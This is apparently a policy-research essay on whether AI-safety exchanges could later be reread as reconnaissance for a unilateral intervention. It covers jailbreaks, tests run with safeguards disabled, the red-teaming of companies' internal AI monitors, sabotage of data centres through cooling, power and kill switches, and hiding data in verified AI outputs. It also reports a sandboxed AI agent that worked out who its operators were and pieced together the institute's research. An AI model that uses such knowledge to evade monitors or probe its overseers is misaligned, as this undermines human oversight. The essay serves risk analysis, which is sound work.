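Suppose a participant in the third exercise asked a partner institute for one of the items below in 2025, and someone later exposed a plan at the participant's own institute. The ratings are judgements.

| Item | Usefulness to a planner | Weight of the request as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Almost none | Almost none |
| Elicitation settings | Low | Low |
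| Full transcripts | Low to moderate | Low for the teams that analysed them, moderate for others |
| Key linking letters to model names | Low to moderate, and falling with time | Moderate, unless the person had to run the models |

Participants needed the task list to do their work, and anyone could download Cybench and Intercode. At most, the list would have given a planner an early look at Kenya's ten new tasks.

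Asking for the elicitation settings was routine because the institutes needed matching setups. Seah and colleagues published the main settings, which applied to models that are now well over a year old, so a reader could learn little from them about how an institute would test a new model. A follow-up question about the settings that British testers use on unreleased models would look stranger, because the exercise didn't involve any such models.

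A full transcript records what an agent did, command by command. The standard cybersecurity runs alone would have produced 2,380 of them (119 tasks, ten attempts each, two models). Transcripts show weaknesses in the test systems as well as in the models. In about half of the Intercode runs, for instance, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. An institute that doesn't fix such problems may underestimate a model. But the models and puzzles here were public, so a planner who knew which models to run could have produced similar transcripts without asking anyone. Analysts from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU needed the transcripts for their work, but a request for them from someone who had only translated tasks into French would need explaining.

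The key matching letters to models would show which product had each weakness. A planner would know, for example, whose agent had obeyed a fraudulent request in Telugu. This would be of limited help in disabling rivals' most advanced systems, and it lost value as developers replaced the tested models. Even without the key, an expert might recognise a model from details that Seah and colleagues give, such as which of the tested languages Model B officially supports and the detailed output settings for Model F.

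Some participants had to know the names of the models they tested. South Korea's institute, for instance, ran Model A at 11 temperatures to see whether its safety changed. People who only labelled results didn't need the names, so if one of them asked for the names, that would be stronger evidence of reconnaissance than a request for the task list or the settings. But an honest participant might also ask out of curiosity, and the institutes had named their model openly in 2024.

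Suppose half of planners and a quarter of honest colleagues would ask for the key. With the starting figures from the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a request would raise the chance of a hidden purpose from 2% to about 4% before an exposure, and from 30% to about 46% after one. Even after an exposure, the person who asked would more likely than not be honest.

### Who could do the rereading

China is outside the network and supplied nothing to the joint tests, so it couldn't complain that a planner had used them to extract information from it. Chinese officials see only the published reports, but after an exposure they might read these with new suspicion. For example, Australia's team found that Model A dealt safely with hidden instructions in four of 13 fraud tasks in English but only one of 13 in Mandarin. Someone in Beijing could interpret this as research into attacking Chinese-language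 systems. The case would be weak, because the institutes also tested languages that their own citizens speak, such as French, Japanese and Korean, and they published what they found.

The member institutes ran the joint tests, so they are the ones that could reread them as reconnaissance. They would have little reason to worry about the models, which belonged to others, and more reason to worry about what they had revealed about their own testing. In 2024, the American and British teams saw that Singapore's software had understated a model's mathematics score by about six points. Singapore corrected the error, but a partner who sees such errors learns something about what an institute can and cannot detect, which is useful to a planner. The third exercise may also have shown which institutes could run hacking tests. Only three ran them, although the members might simply have divided the work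 that way.

How much a planner could have collected depended on where the planner worked. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, and its partners sent it translations and labels. If the planner had worked there, every one of those partners would have shared something that could be reread as reconnaissance. Elsewhere, the published division of labour would help honest people defend themselves. For example, an analyst in Nairobi who had asked for transcripts could point out that Kenya's institute was helping to analyse them.

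If the planner had worked at the American institute, the British and Singaporean teams would probably re-examine the code and logs they exchanged in 2024. They would have much less to examine from the third exercise, because the United States took no part in it. American and British testers have received more sensitive material from AI companies.

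## Red-team findings shared between developers and government institutes

The network's joint exercises were mainly about methods. Testing a model before release involves more sensitive information. The developer gives the institute early access to the model, often with some safeguards removed, and sometimes shares its own test results. The testers then find weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. If someone at the institute turned out to be planning a unilateral AI intervention, the developer could reread much of this exchange as reconnaissance.

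### What developers provide

UK AISI says it began testing models before release between October 2023 and February 2024. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test advanced models jointly, share access to them and make it easier for experts to move between the two institutes. They published two joint tests that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The developers have replaced both models several times since, so weaknesses in them are of little use to anyone now. The agreement still matters because a company that gives one institute access may in effect give it to both, although it can presumably set conditions.

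The cooperation became closer in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers), CyberScoop reported. The researchers studied how well the models resisted malicious hackers and prevented misuse by legitimate users. The institutes also examined what ChatGPT could do in cyber, chemical and biological fields, and later red-teamed OpenAI's agents.

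UK AISI has since extended this work. In November 2025 it described its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, a tendency to act against what the model's developers or users want. It announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind the next month and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. By July it was also red-teaming the monitors that leading AI companies use to catch AI systems misbehaving inside the company. Much of this is voluntary. In the United States, October 2026 guidance from agencies including the NSA recommended independent testing but did not require it (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

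Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what the public can get it to do. Testers need to turn the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately tested models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

Some of these items would help a planner more than others. Early access shows how close a developer is to a decisive capability, but that advantage ends when the model is released. A way around a rival model's safeguards allows dangerous misuse but doesn't stop the rival from running the model. Knowing what a company's internal monitors miss would probably be more useful, because an attack from inside the company would have to get past them. The company's own test results could point the planner to problems that an outside tester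 would take months to find.

The unrestricted model may be more useful than anything the testers write down, because a planner with access to it could try to use it on a real target. Asking for any of these things is part of a tester's job, but wanting to keep the unrestricted model after the test would be stranger.

Testing can also reveal information about the institute. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent was open-source software under the institute's control. But if a developer received the records of a similar test on its own model, a planner at that company could learn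 how the institute works, and the institute would be the one with a complaint about reconnaissance.

### The December 2026 cyber-range test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest range so far. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended company and contained a planted route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger protections and no planted route.

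Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design of the range, a network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research division's systems and gave it no further guidance.

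| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical problem ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it.

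The test is close to part of OpenAI's definition of "critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many real critical systems without human help, but Zero Energy did not test this.

The institute listed several reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network or responding to alarms. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The institute plans to correct this and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

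Irregular, a company that also tests AI models, reached a somewhat more reassuring conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Both results can be right, because the testers used different targets and Zero Energy was easier to enter than its builders intended.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a good security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

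The institute published many details of the test, including its design, its costs, the setup error and the general kinds of work the models did. It is less clear what it held back. The public versions of the models have cyber safeguards, so ordinary users cannot simply repeat the test. Full records of successful runs would be much more sensitive than the scores, because they would show how the models got in. The institute said the models can probably do more than it reported, but this was a judgement about the limits of its test and doesn't mean it was hiding better results.

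If a planner were discovered at the institute, OpenAI would worry less about the published figures than about who could use the unrestricted models, what they used them for, and whether anyone copied the records. If the planner worked at OpenAI, British officials would look at what the company had learned about the range. The range's design reflects what British experts consider a well-protected network, so records of how a model got through could show which of their assumptions are wrong.

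### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI shared another set of findings in stages. While testing unreleased models, each independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December 2026, they said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

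The NSA had already given a public warning on 2 December, when it urged the operators of sensitive American systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The newer standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

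At least one private company also knew more than the public. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security firm Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing but couldn't yet give all the details. The public learned that the weaknesses exist and what to do about them. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reported that the AI companies restricted access to the findings among their own staff and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

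Each of these groups would have different suspicions if someone later exposed a planner inside the US government.

| Who | What they heard | What they might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least enough to confirm that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use | Washington had kept the most useful part from it |
| Cloudflare | A briefing that it could not fully repeat | It had supported a public warning without knowing the whole purpose |
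| Other governments, including China | The public statements, and possibly private briefings | American agencies were reading their communications before the warning |
| Outside cryptographers and the public | The public statements | There was an immediate threat after all |

Most of these complaints would be about deception, not reconnaissance. The two companies, for example, found the weaknesses in mathematics that anyone could study, not in information from China. But a weakness in widely used encryption is also a weakness in Chinese systems, so an American planner could have learned something important about a target that took no part in any exchange.

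The order is harder to interpret because the NSA both protects sensitive American systems and intercepts foreign communications, so a flaw in encryption is both a problem and an opportunity for it. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. An official might have made that request to keep the weaknesses for American spies, or out of fear of leaks. The companies appeared to be continuing the research, and argued that slowing legitimate work wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

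There is also good evidence that the secrecy was ordinary caution. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two earlier findings. One significantly weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved an attack on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic seems to weigh potential harm when deciding what to publish. A government that wanted to exploit the newer weaknesses would also have had little reason to tell everyone to replace the affected methods.

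The missing dates are a bigger problem because nobody outside can tell whether the US government knew about the weaknesses for days or months before warning others. A government might legitimately need several weeks to check such a finding and prepare advice, but it could also use that time to read other countries' messages. The companies could publish the dates after most organisations have moved to the new standards, when the dates would be less useful to attackers.

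The warning also gives governments good reason to start asking one another which systems still use the old encryption methods, and those questions could be reconnaissance. Whitehouse told reporters that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, a figure too general to help an attacker much. Under the NCSC's timetable, the highest-priority services should move by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. An ally coordinating the change would ask Britain for a list of the important systems due to move last, but someone planning an attack could use the same list to choose targets.

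### Chinese models and tests without an exchange

Testers can learn a lot about a rival's models without the rival's cooperation. The American institute, CAISI, has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI after their release. Many of these are open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download. A tester can run such a model on its own computers as often as it likes without the developer knowing.

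In late 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40%, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 16.7% for the original DeepSeek R1. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The model had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own.

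The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, but they still learned a good deal:

- Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts.
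- It scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored 24%.
- It never achieved the most serious outcome in that test, full control of the target program. The strongest models averaged 20 successes in 41 tasks.
- Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed, which removed the need to rely on its hosting.

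From these public results, a planner can largely tell who is close to a decisive capability. In 2026, UK AISI also found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

China could object to the tests, especially the political ones, but it couldn't claim to have supplied the results in confidence. After an exposure, officials in Beijing might see CAISI's comparisons as a ranking of targets. The case for that reading would be weak, because CAISI published the comparisons and has an ordinary reason to study foreign models that Americans use.

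Testers learn little from a model's release about any stronger model the company hasn't released, or about how the company protects its computers. A Chinese tester who examined the leading closed American models in the same way would learn less, because the public versions have safeguards and the weights are secret. CAISI could compare Kimi K3 with those models at full strength because it had versions of them with safeguards disabled. So the institutes can test Chinese open models quite thoroughly without an exchange, but they need American companies' cooperation to test closed American models as thoroughly.

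### Which findings stay useful

Some red-team findings lose their value as soon as somebody fixes the flaw. OpenAI checks its new models against ways around the safeguards that testers found in earlier periods. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to get forbidden cyber help in the company's own test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with a list of tricks that worked on the older model would therefore find that many no longer worked. The rest might be especially useful, since about one attempt in twelve still succeeded.

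Other findings stay useful for longer. A developer can repair one hole in an internal monitor in a week but may keep the monitor's basic design for years. An institute may also notice that a company usually takes a month to fix serious problems, and fixing one problem doesn't make that observation out of date. A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method is particularly hard to fix, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it. If the weakness lets an attacker read encrypted messages, replacing the method won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

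Access to a strong model without safeguards is also a temporary advantage, but it fades when others get similar models rather than when a flaw is repaired. Haigh expected open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027. After that, access to the unrestricted Astra models would help a planner less. For most of a year, though, the advantage could be considerable.

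The usual defence of sharing flaws is that developers can't fix what they don't know about, and there is some evidence for it. In December 2025, the British technology ministry's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute's testers had once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. The ministry didn't separate the effect of the institute's reports from that of the companies' own work, and every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

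The defence is weaker for the time between a report and a fix. The average number of unfixed flaws an institute knows about is the rate at which it finds them multiplied by the average time developers take to fix them. If it finds four a month and a fix takes half a month, it will know of two unfixed flaws on average. A planner on its staff would usually have a flaw to exploit, though no single flaw would stay usable for long. If developers halved the time to a fix, the average would fall to one.

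In most cases, not reporting a flaw would be worse. The flaw would remain without the company knowing about it, and the tester who found it could still misuse it. Someone else could also find it, perhaps with AI. So the danger from a planner is more a reason to fix flaws quickly and limit who sees them than to stop testing.

Limiting access to findings can also hide mistakes that several companies share. An institute could give the details of each flaw only to the tester who found it and the engineers who will fix it, and record everyone who opens the report. But an institute that works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft can notice shared mistakes that none of them could easily find alone, provided some of its staff see unfixed flaws from all four. Those staff are also the people a planner would most like to recruit.

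## Computing power and the inspection of data centres

To stop a rival from building its next AI model, a planner would probably have to interfere with the machines the rival needs, not just find flaws in its current models. Those machines are in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Compute is therefore the most physical topic in AI safety exchanges, and a list of facts about it looks more like a list of targets than a list about any other topic would.

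An intervention could target chips before or after they reach a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies produce them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Halting production would therefore mean stopping a handful of sites. Once the chips are in a data centre, its operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this concentration as helpful because it would let governments enforce an agreement, but it would also help anyone planning an intervention.

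### Sabotage as open policy

Some people discuss attacks on AI projects quite openly. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is the best-known discussion of sabotage as state policy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Any state that tried would have to expect others to sabotage its project, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

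"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating options for disrupting a rival's AI project. States begin with espionage. Once they know what to target, they can move on to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or nearby power plants, and finally to physical attacks on the data centre. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

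Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks and distinguish their idea from a pivotal act. The two do differ, because a threat can deter only those who know about it while a hidden plan depends on surprise, but both start with identifying targets.

The Center for AI Safety calls on policymakers to "put this strategy into action". If a government did so, an official who asked about a rival's cooling systems might be preparing to carry out a publicly declared policy. The question would then be weaker evidence of a hidden plan, though this would be unlikely to reassure the rival.

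Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that pursuing total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that poor intelligence is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They propose more transparency, including inspections and checks on where chips are. This would probably prevent some mistaken attacks, but it would also make a deliberate attack more accurate. Whether it makes the target safer therefore depends on the other side's intentions, which the target doesn't know.

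*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice is awkward for anyone worried about a hidden plan, because a data centre left vulnerable for the sake of deterrence is also vulnerable to the planner.

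Critics also question whether MAIM has a clear red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line for MAIM, and add that some ambiguity can help to deter. To enforce such a line, a state would have to know what its rival's chips were doing, which it cannot see from outside the data centre.

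### What the proposed checks would disclose

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the many proposed verification methods into six layers: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

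Some of these checks need sensitive details to work, while others expose details they don't need. The table gives a judgement for each item.

| Item | What the check needs | What a planner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The number and type of chips, with identifiers so that nobody counts one twice | Roughly who could train the strongest models |
| Locations | The exact building for an inspection, but perhaps only the country for an export rule | Where to attack |
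| Workload records | Whether the work followed the rules; the raw records merely expose code, models and customers' data | What the owner is building and how far along it is |
| Network layout | Every connection to the outside, but usually not the wiring between chips | Where to break in or cut the site off |
| Physical security | Whether anyone could tamper with the chips or the monitoring equipment, but not the guards' schedule | How to get in and how soon somebody would notice |
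| Inspectors' access | Entry to the places where chips and monitoring equipment are | Anything else the inspectors see on the way |

Even a check that only counts chips can expose other details about a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests matching chips to unique identifiers, then comparing the data centre's expected power use with its actual use. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips that should draw about 10 megawatts, and the meter shows 13. The difference could come from 3,000 undeclared chips or an inefficient cooling system. The check needs only the meter reading, but an inspector who comes to verify the meter may also see where the power lines enter the building.

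Finer measurements might show what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip as a way to check an owner's claims about what the chip is running, including when the owner hides training within the ordinary use of a finished model.

Some checks don't require a visit to the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a scheme in which buyers must return particular chips at short notice to show that they haven't passed them on to somebody else. The paper also lists live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and rates them as relatively invasive. Such a tour would create a record of what the auditor wanted to see. An auditor who asked to see the backup generators far more often than the chips would have trouble explaining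 why if the record were exposed.

Locations are harder to protect, because an agreement that covers everyone needs a complete list of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of MIRI (2025), is the most demanding proposal. Under this draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would allow groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition could also disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

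A planner who wanted to stop all rival projects would need a complete list, and so would the coalition, because neither could risk missing one. Hiding details cannot remove this overlap. The coalition could limit who sees the whole list, but someone would have to see it.

A few proposals would allow someone to disable chips as well as gather information. Koopmanschap and Barten found such kill switches in four of the eight. A planner who gained control of them could disable the chips without knowing where the data centre was or how to get past its guards. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

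### Confirming a claim while revealing little else

Verification needn't expose the work being verified. A Lawfare article describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and share only the result, in a form that lets the other party confirm that the right program and data were used. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that AI inspectors would examine a site and report only a verdict.

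Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, works out a design for two rival governments. Cankaya is a researcher at MIRI and presents it as a working draft. It would operate in six steps:

1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables between the monitored AI servers and the outside world. They convert the passing data into hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it.
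2. The taps send only the hashes to the verifying government, along an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as strands of glass fused together, gives the data centre's owner a copy of the same signal. The owner recalculates the hashes to make sure that nothing else went out.
3. The owner keeps the original data and a list of what each part of it supposedly was, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer.
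4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into a set of isolated computers inside its own facility.
5. Each side relies on its own computer there. Both computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI system's work to see whether they get the same output, and look for forbidden uses.
6. If the two computers agree, they release a short verdict. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that they checked.

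The verifier needs to check only a small random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who falsifies one record in 1,000. A verifier who checks 3,200 records would catch the owner about 96% of the time, however much data the centre handles.

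The design also doesn't require the two governments to trust the same chip, a considerable advantage because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip has no hidden weakness. Security features built into the AI chips would be neater, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the current versions as better suited to tasks on one chip than to certifying a leading model's whole training run.

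One of several remaining problems is that the owner could hide information in the AI's answers. When a computer reruns an AI system's work, tiny differences in the arithmetic can change the output, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheating owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the amount that could be hidden. If nobody solves the problem, verifiers may well ask for more intrusive access.

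The taps are also useless if the owner can send data out some other way. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the people who enter, and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would check the optical parts at random. So a system that reveals almost nothing about the computing would still put foreign equipment, and probably foreign visitors, inside the building. Iraq came to regret giving UNSCOM this kind of access.

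A hostile verifier might exploit false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, with more disclosure at each stage, but the draft doesn't yet include a procedure. The verifier could deliberately cause errors to trigger that disclosure. The proposed limit on how many faults the owner tolerates would make this harder to repeat, but one investigation might reveal enough.

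As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested their tap on real hardware. The engineering firm Amodo has been building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

For the purposes of an intervention, the most important gap in the design is that Cankaya considers only a hostile verifier who wants to steal models, code or training data. For someone who wants to disable the data centre, it would be enough to know the address, the entrances and the cables, which the hashes do not conceal. The design also covers only facilities that the owner has declared, so a government that suspected a secret one would still have to look for it.

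### What is already public

A planner could find the largest data centres without information from an exchange. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued them from building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its survey located facilities with about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. The survey covered only large facilities, so a more thorough search could probably find more.

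In satellite images, cooling equipment is the clearest sign that a large building is a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also list it as a target, so an attacker who uses it to identify the building also learns where to aim.

Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining roughly 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. A planner could therefore learn much about which companies have the most chips from public sources, but would still not know where most of the chips are.

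Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites are much harder to find. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100s, so declarations under it could cover sites more than 600 times smaller than those that satellites reliably find. A planner would learn almost nothing from confirmation of a famous data centre's address, but might learn a good deal from the address of an unremarkable building with a few hundred chips, if so few chips could support a dangerous project.

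Companies also discuss data-centre security in public. NIST (2026) published the agenda of an American workshop in July where speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Qualcomm talked about the design and security of AI data centres. A representative of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees America's spy agencies, gave the opening remarks. The workshop would be poor evidence of reconnaissance, since the organisers published the programme and the talks covered general subjects, but a foreign official could still make it sound sinister after an exposure.

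### What an inspector or a colleague would add

A government capable of attacking a data centre already has satellites, hackers and agents, so it may not need help from a scientist. Hendrycks and Khoja offer some support for this view, writing that intelligence agencies don't need much excuse to spy on rival AI projects and that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax".

The objection is mostly right about conversations at scientists' dialogues. A professor of computer science is unlikely to know which substation supplies a particular data centre, and an intelligence agency would have better people to ask. An engineer from a cloud company might know, but would also be more likely to find the question odd.

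The objection is weaker for inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that states can learn the broad outline of a rival's investments in compute and power on their own, but can't reliably learn in detail what the rival is computing. It concludes that verification requires the rival's cooperation. If that is right, cooperation would by design give a government information its spies could not reliably get. A planner could use it to distinguish a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is answering customers' questions, and so decide what to attack and when.

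An inspector could also confirm a spy's guesses. For example, satellite images may show that a site has two large electrical connections, but not whether either could run the site alone. An inspector who walked past the switchgear might be able to tell. That knowledge would be more useful to someone planning limited sabotage than to someone prepared to bomb the whole site.

The objection also depends on the planner working for a powerful state. A planner inside an AI company or a small institute could buy satellite images but would probably have no agents in foreign data centres. A registry or an inspector's notes could then replace years of espionage. People at such organisations are also more likely than spies to have an honest reason to see such records.

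Information about buildings stays useful for longer than most of what testers learn about models, because a data centre doesn't move and rerouting its power supply is expensive. An owner who discovered that someone was planning an attack could change the locks and the guards' routine within days, but not the location or the power supply.

### What has been exchanged and what is only proposed

Most of these disclosures have not happened. There is no public sign that the United States and China have given each other registries of chips, records of workloads or access to each other's AI data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

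Even declarations of compute are still some way off. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, discussed a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree on such declarations and on a pause in AI training by 2029. He warned that China is hesitant to offer the transparency the plan requires and may see such proposals as a covert way to contain it. China is therefore likely to be somewhat suspicious of the motive behind them, even if nobody finds evidence of a hidden aim.

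So far, people have mostly exchanged ideas about method, in published papers and at meetings. Even verification research, which Bucknall and colleagues rated well for cooperation, involves questions that could later look like reconnaissance. Researchers have to ask how someone might hide a data centre or bypass a network tap, because a verification scheme that ignores these possibilities won't work. In a published draft, Cankaya asks readers how much covert computing would be enough to matter. A dialogue participant who had asked a Chinese colleague the same question could point to that draft.

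A question about a particular building would be stronger evidence of reconnaissance. A researcher can design a network tap without knowing where a company keeps its spare transformers, so few honest researchers would ask. Once inspections began, some inspectors would have good reason to ask about a particular site's power supply. The question would then be weaker evidence of reconnaissance, even though the answers would be more useful. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from other sensitive sites where possible, which would at least limit what else an inspector could see.

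## US-China talks on governance and AI incidents

Inspections of AI data centres remain a proposal, but American and Chinese officials already meet to discuss AI risks and are setting up their incident channel. A planner would learn little about models or chips from these talks, but might learn who makes decisions on the other side and how quickly they act.

### From expert dialogue to incident channel

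The unofficial talks came first. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Two American participants, former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said that the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not trust, and that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of it. He also said that participants want to help one another understand "where the trajectories are headed".

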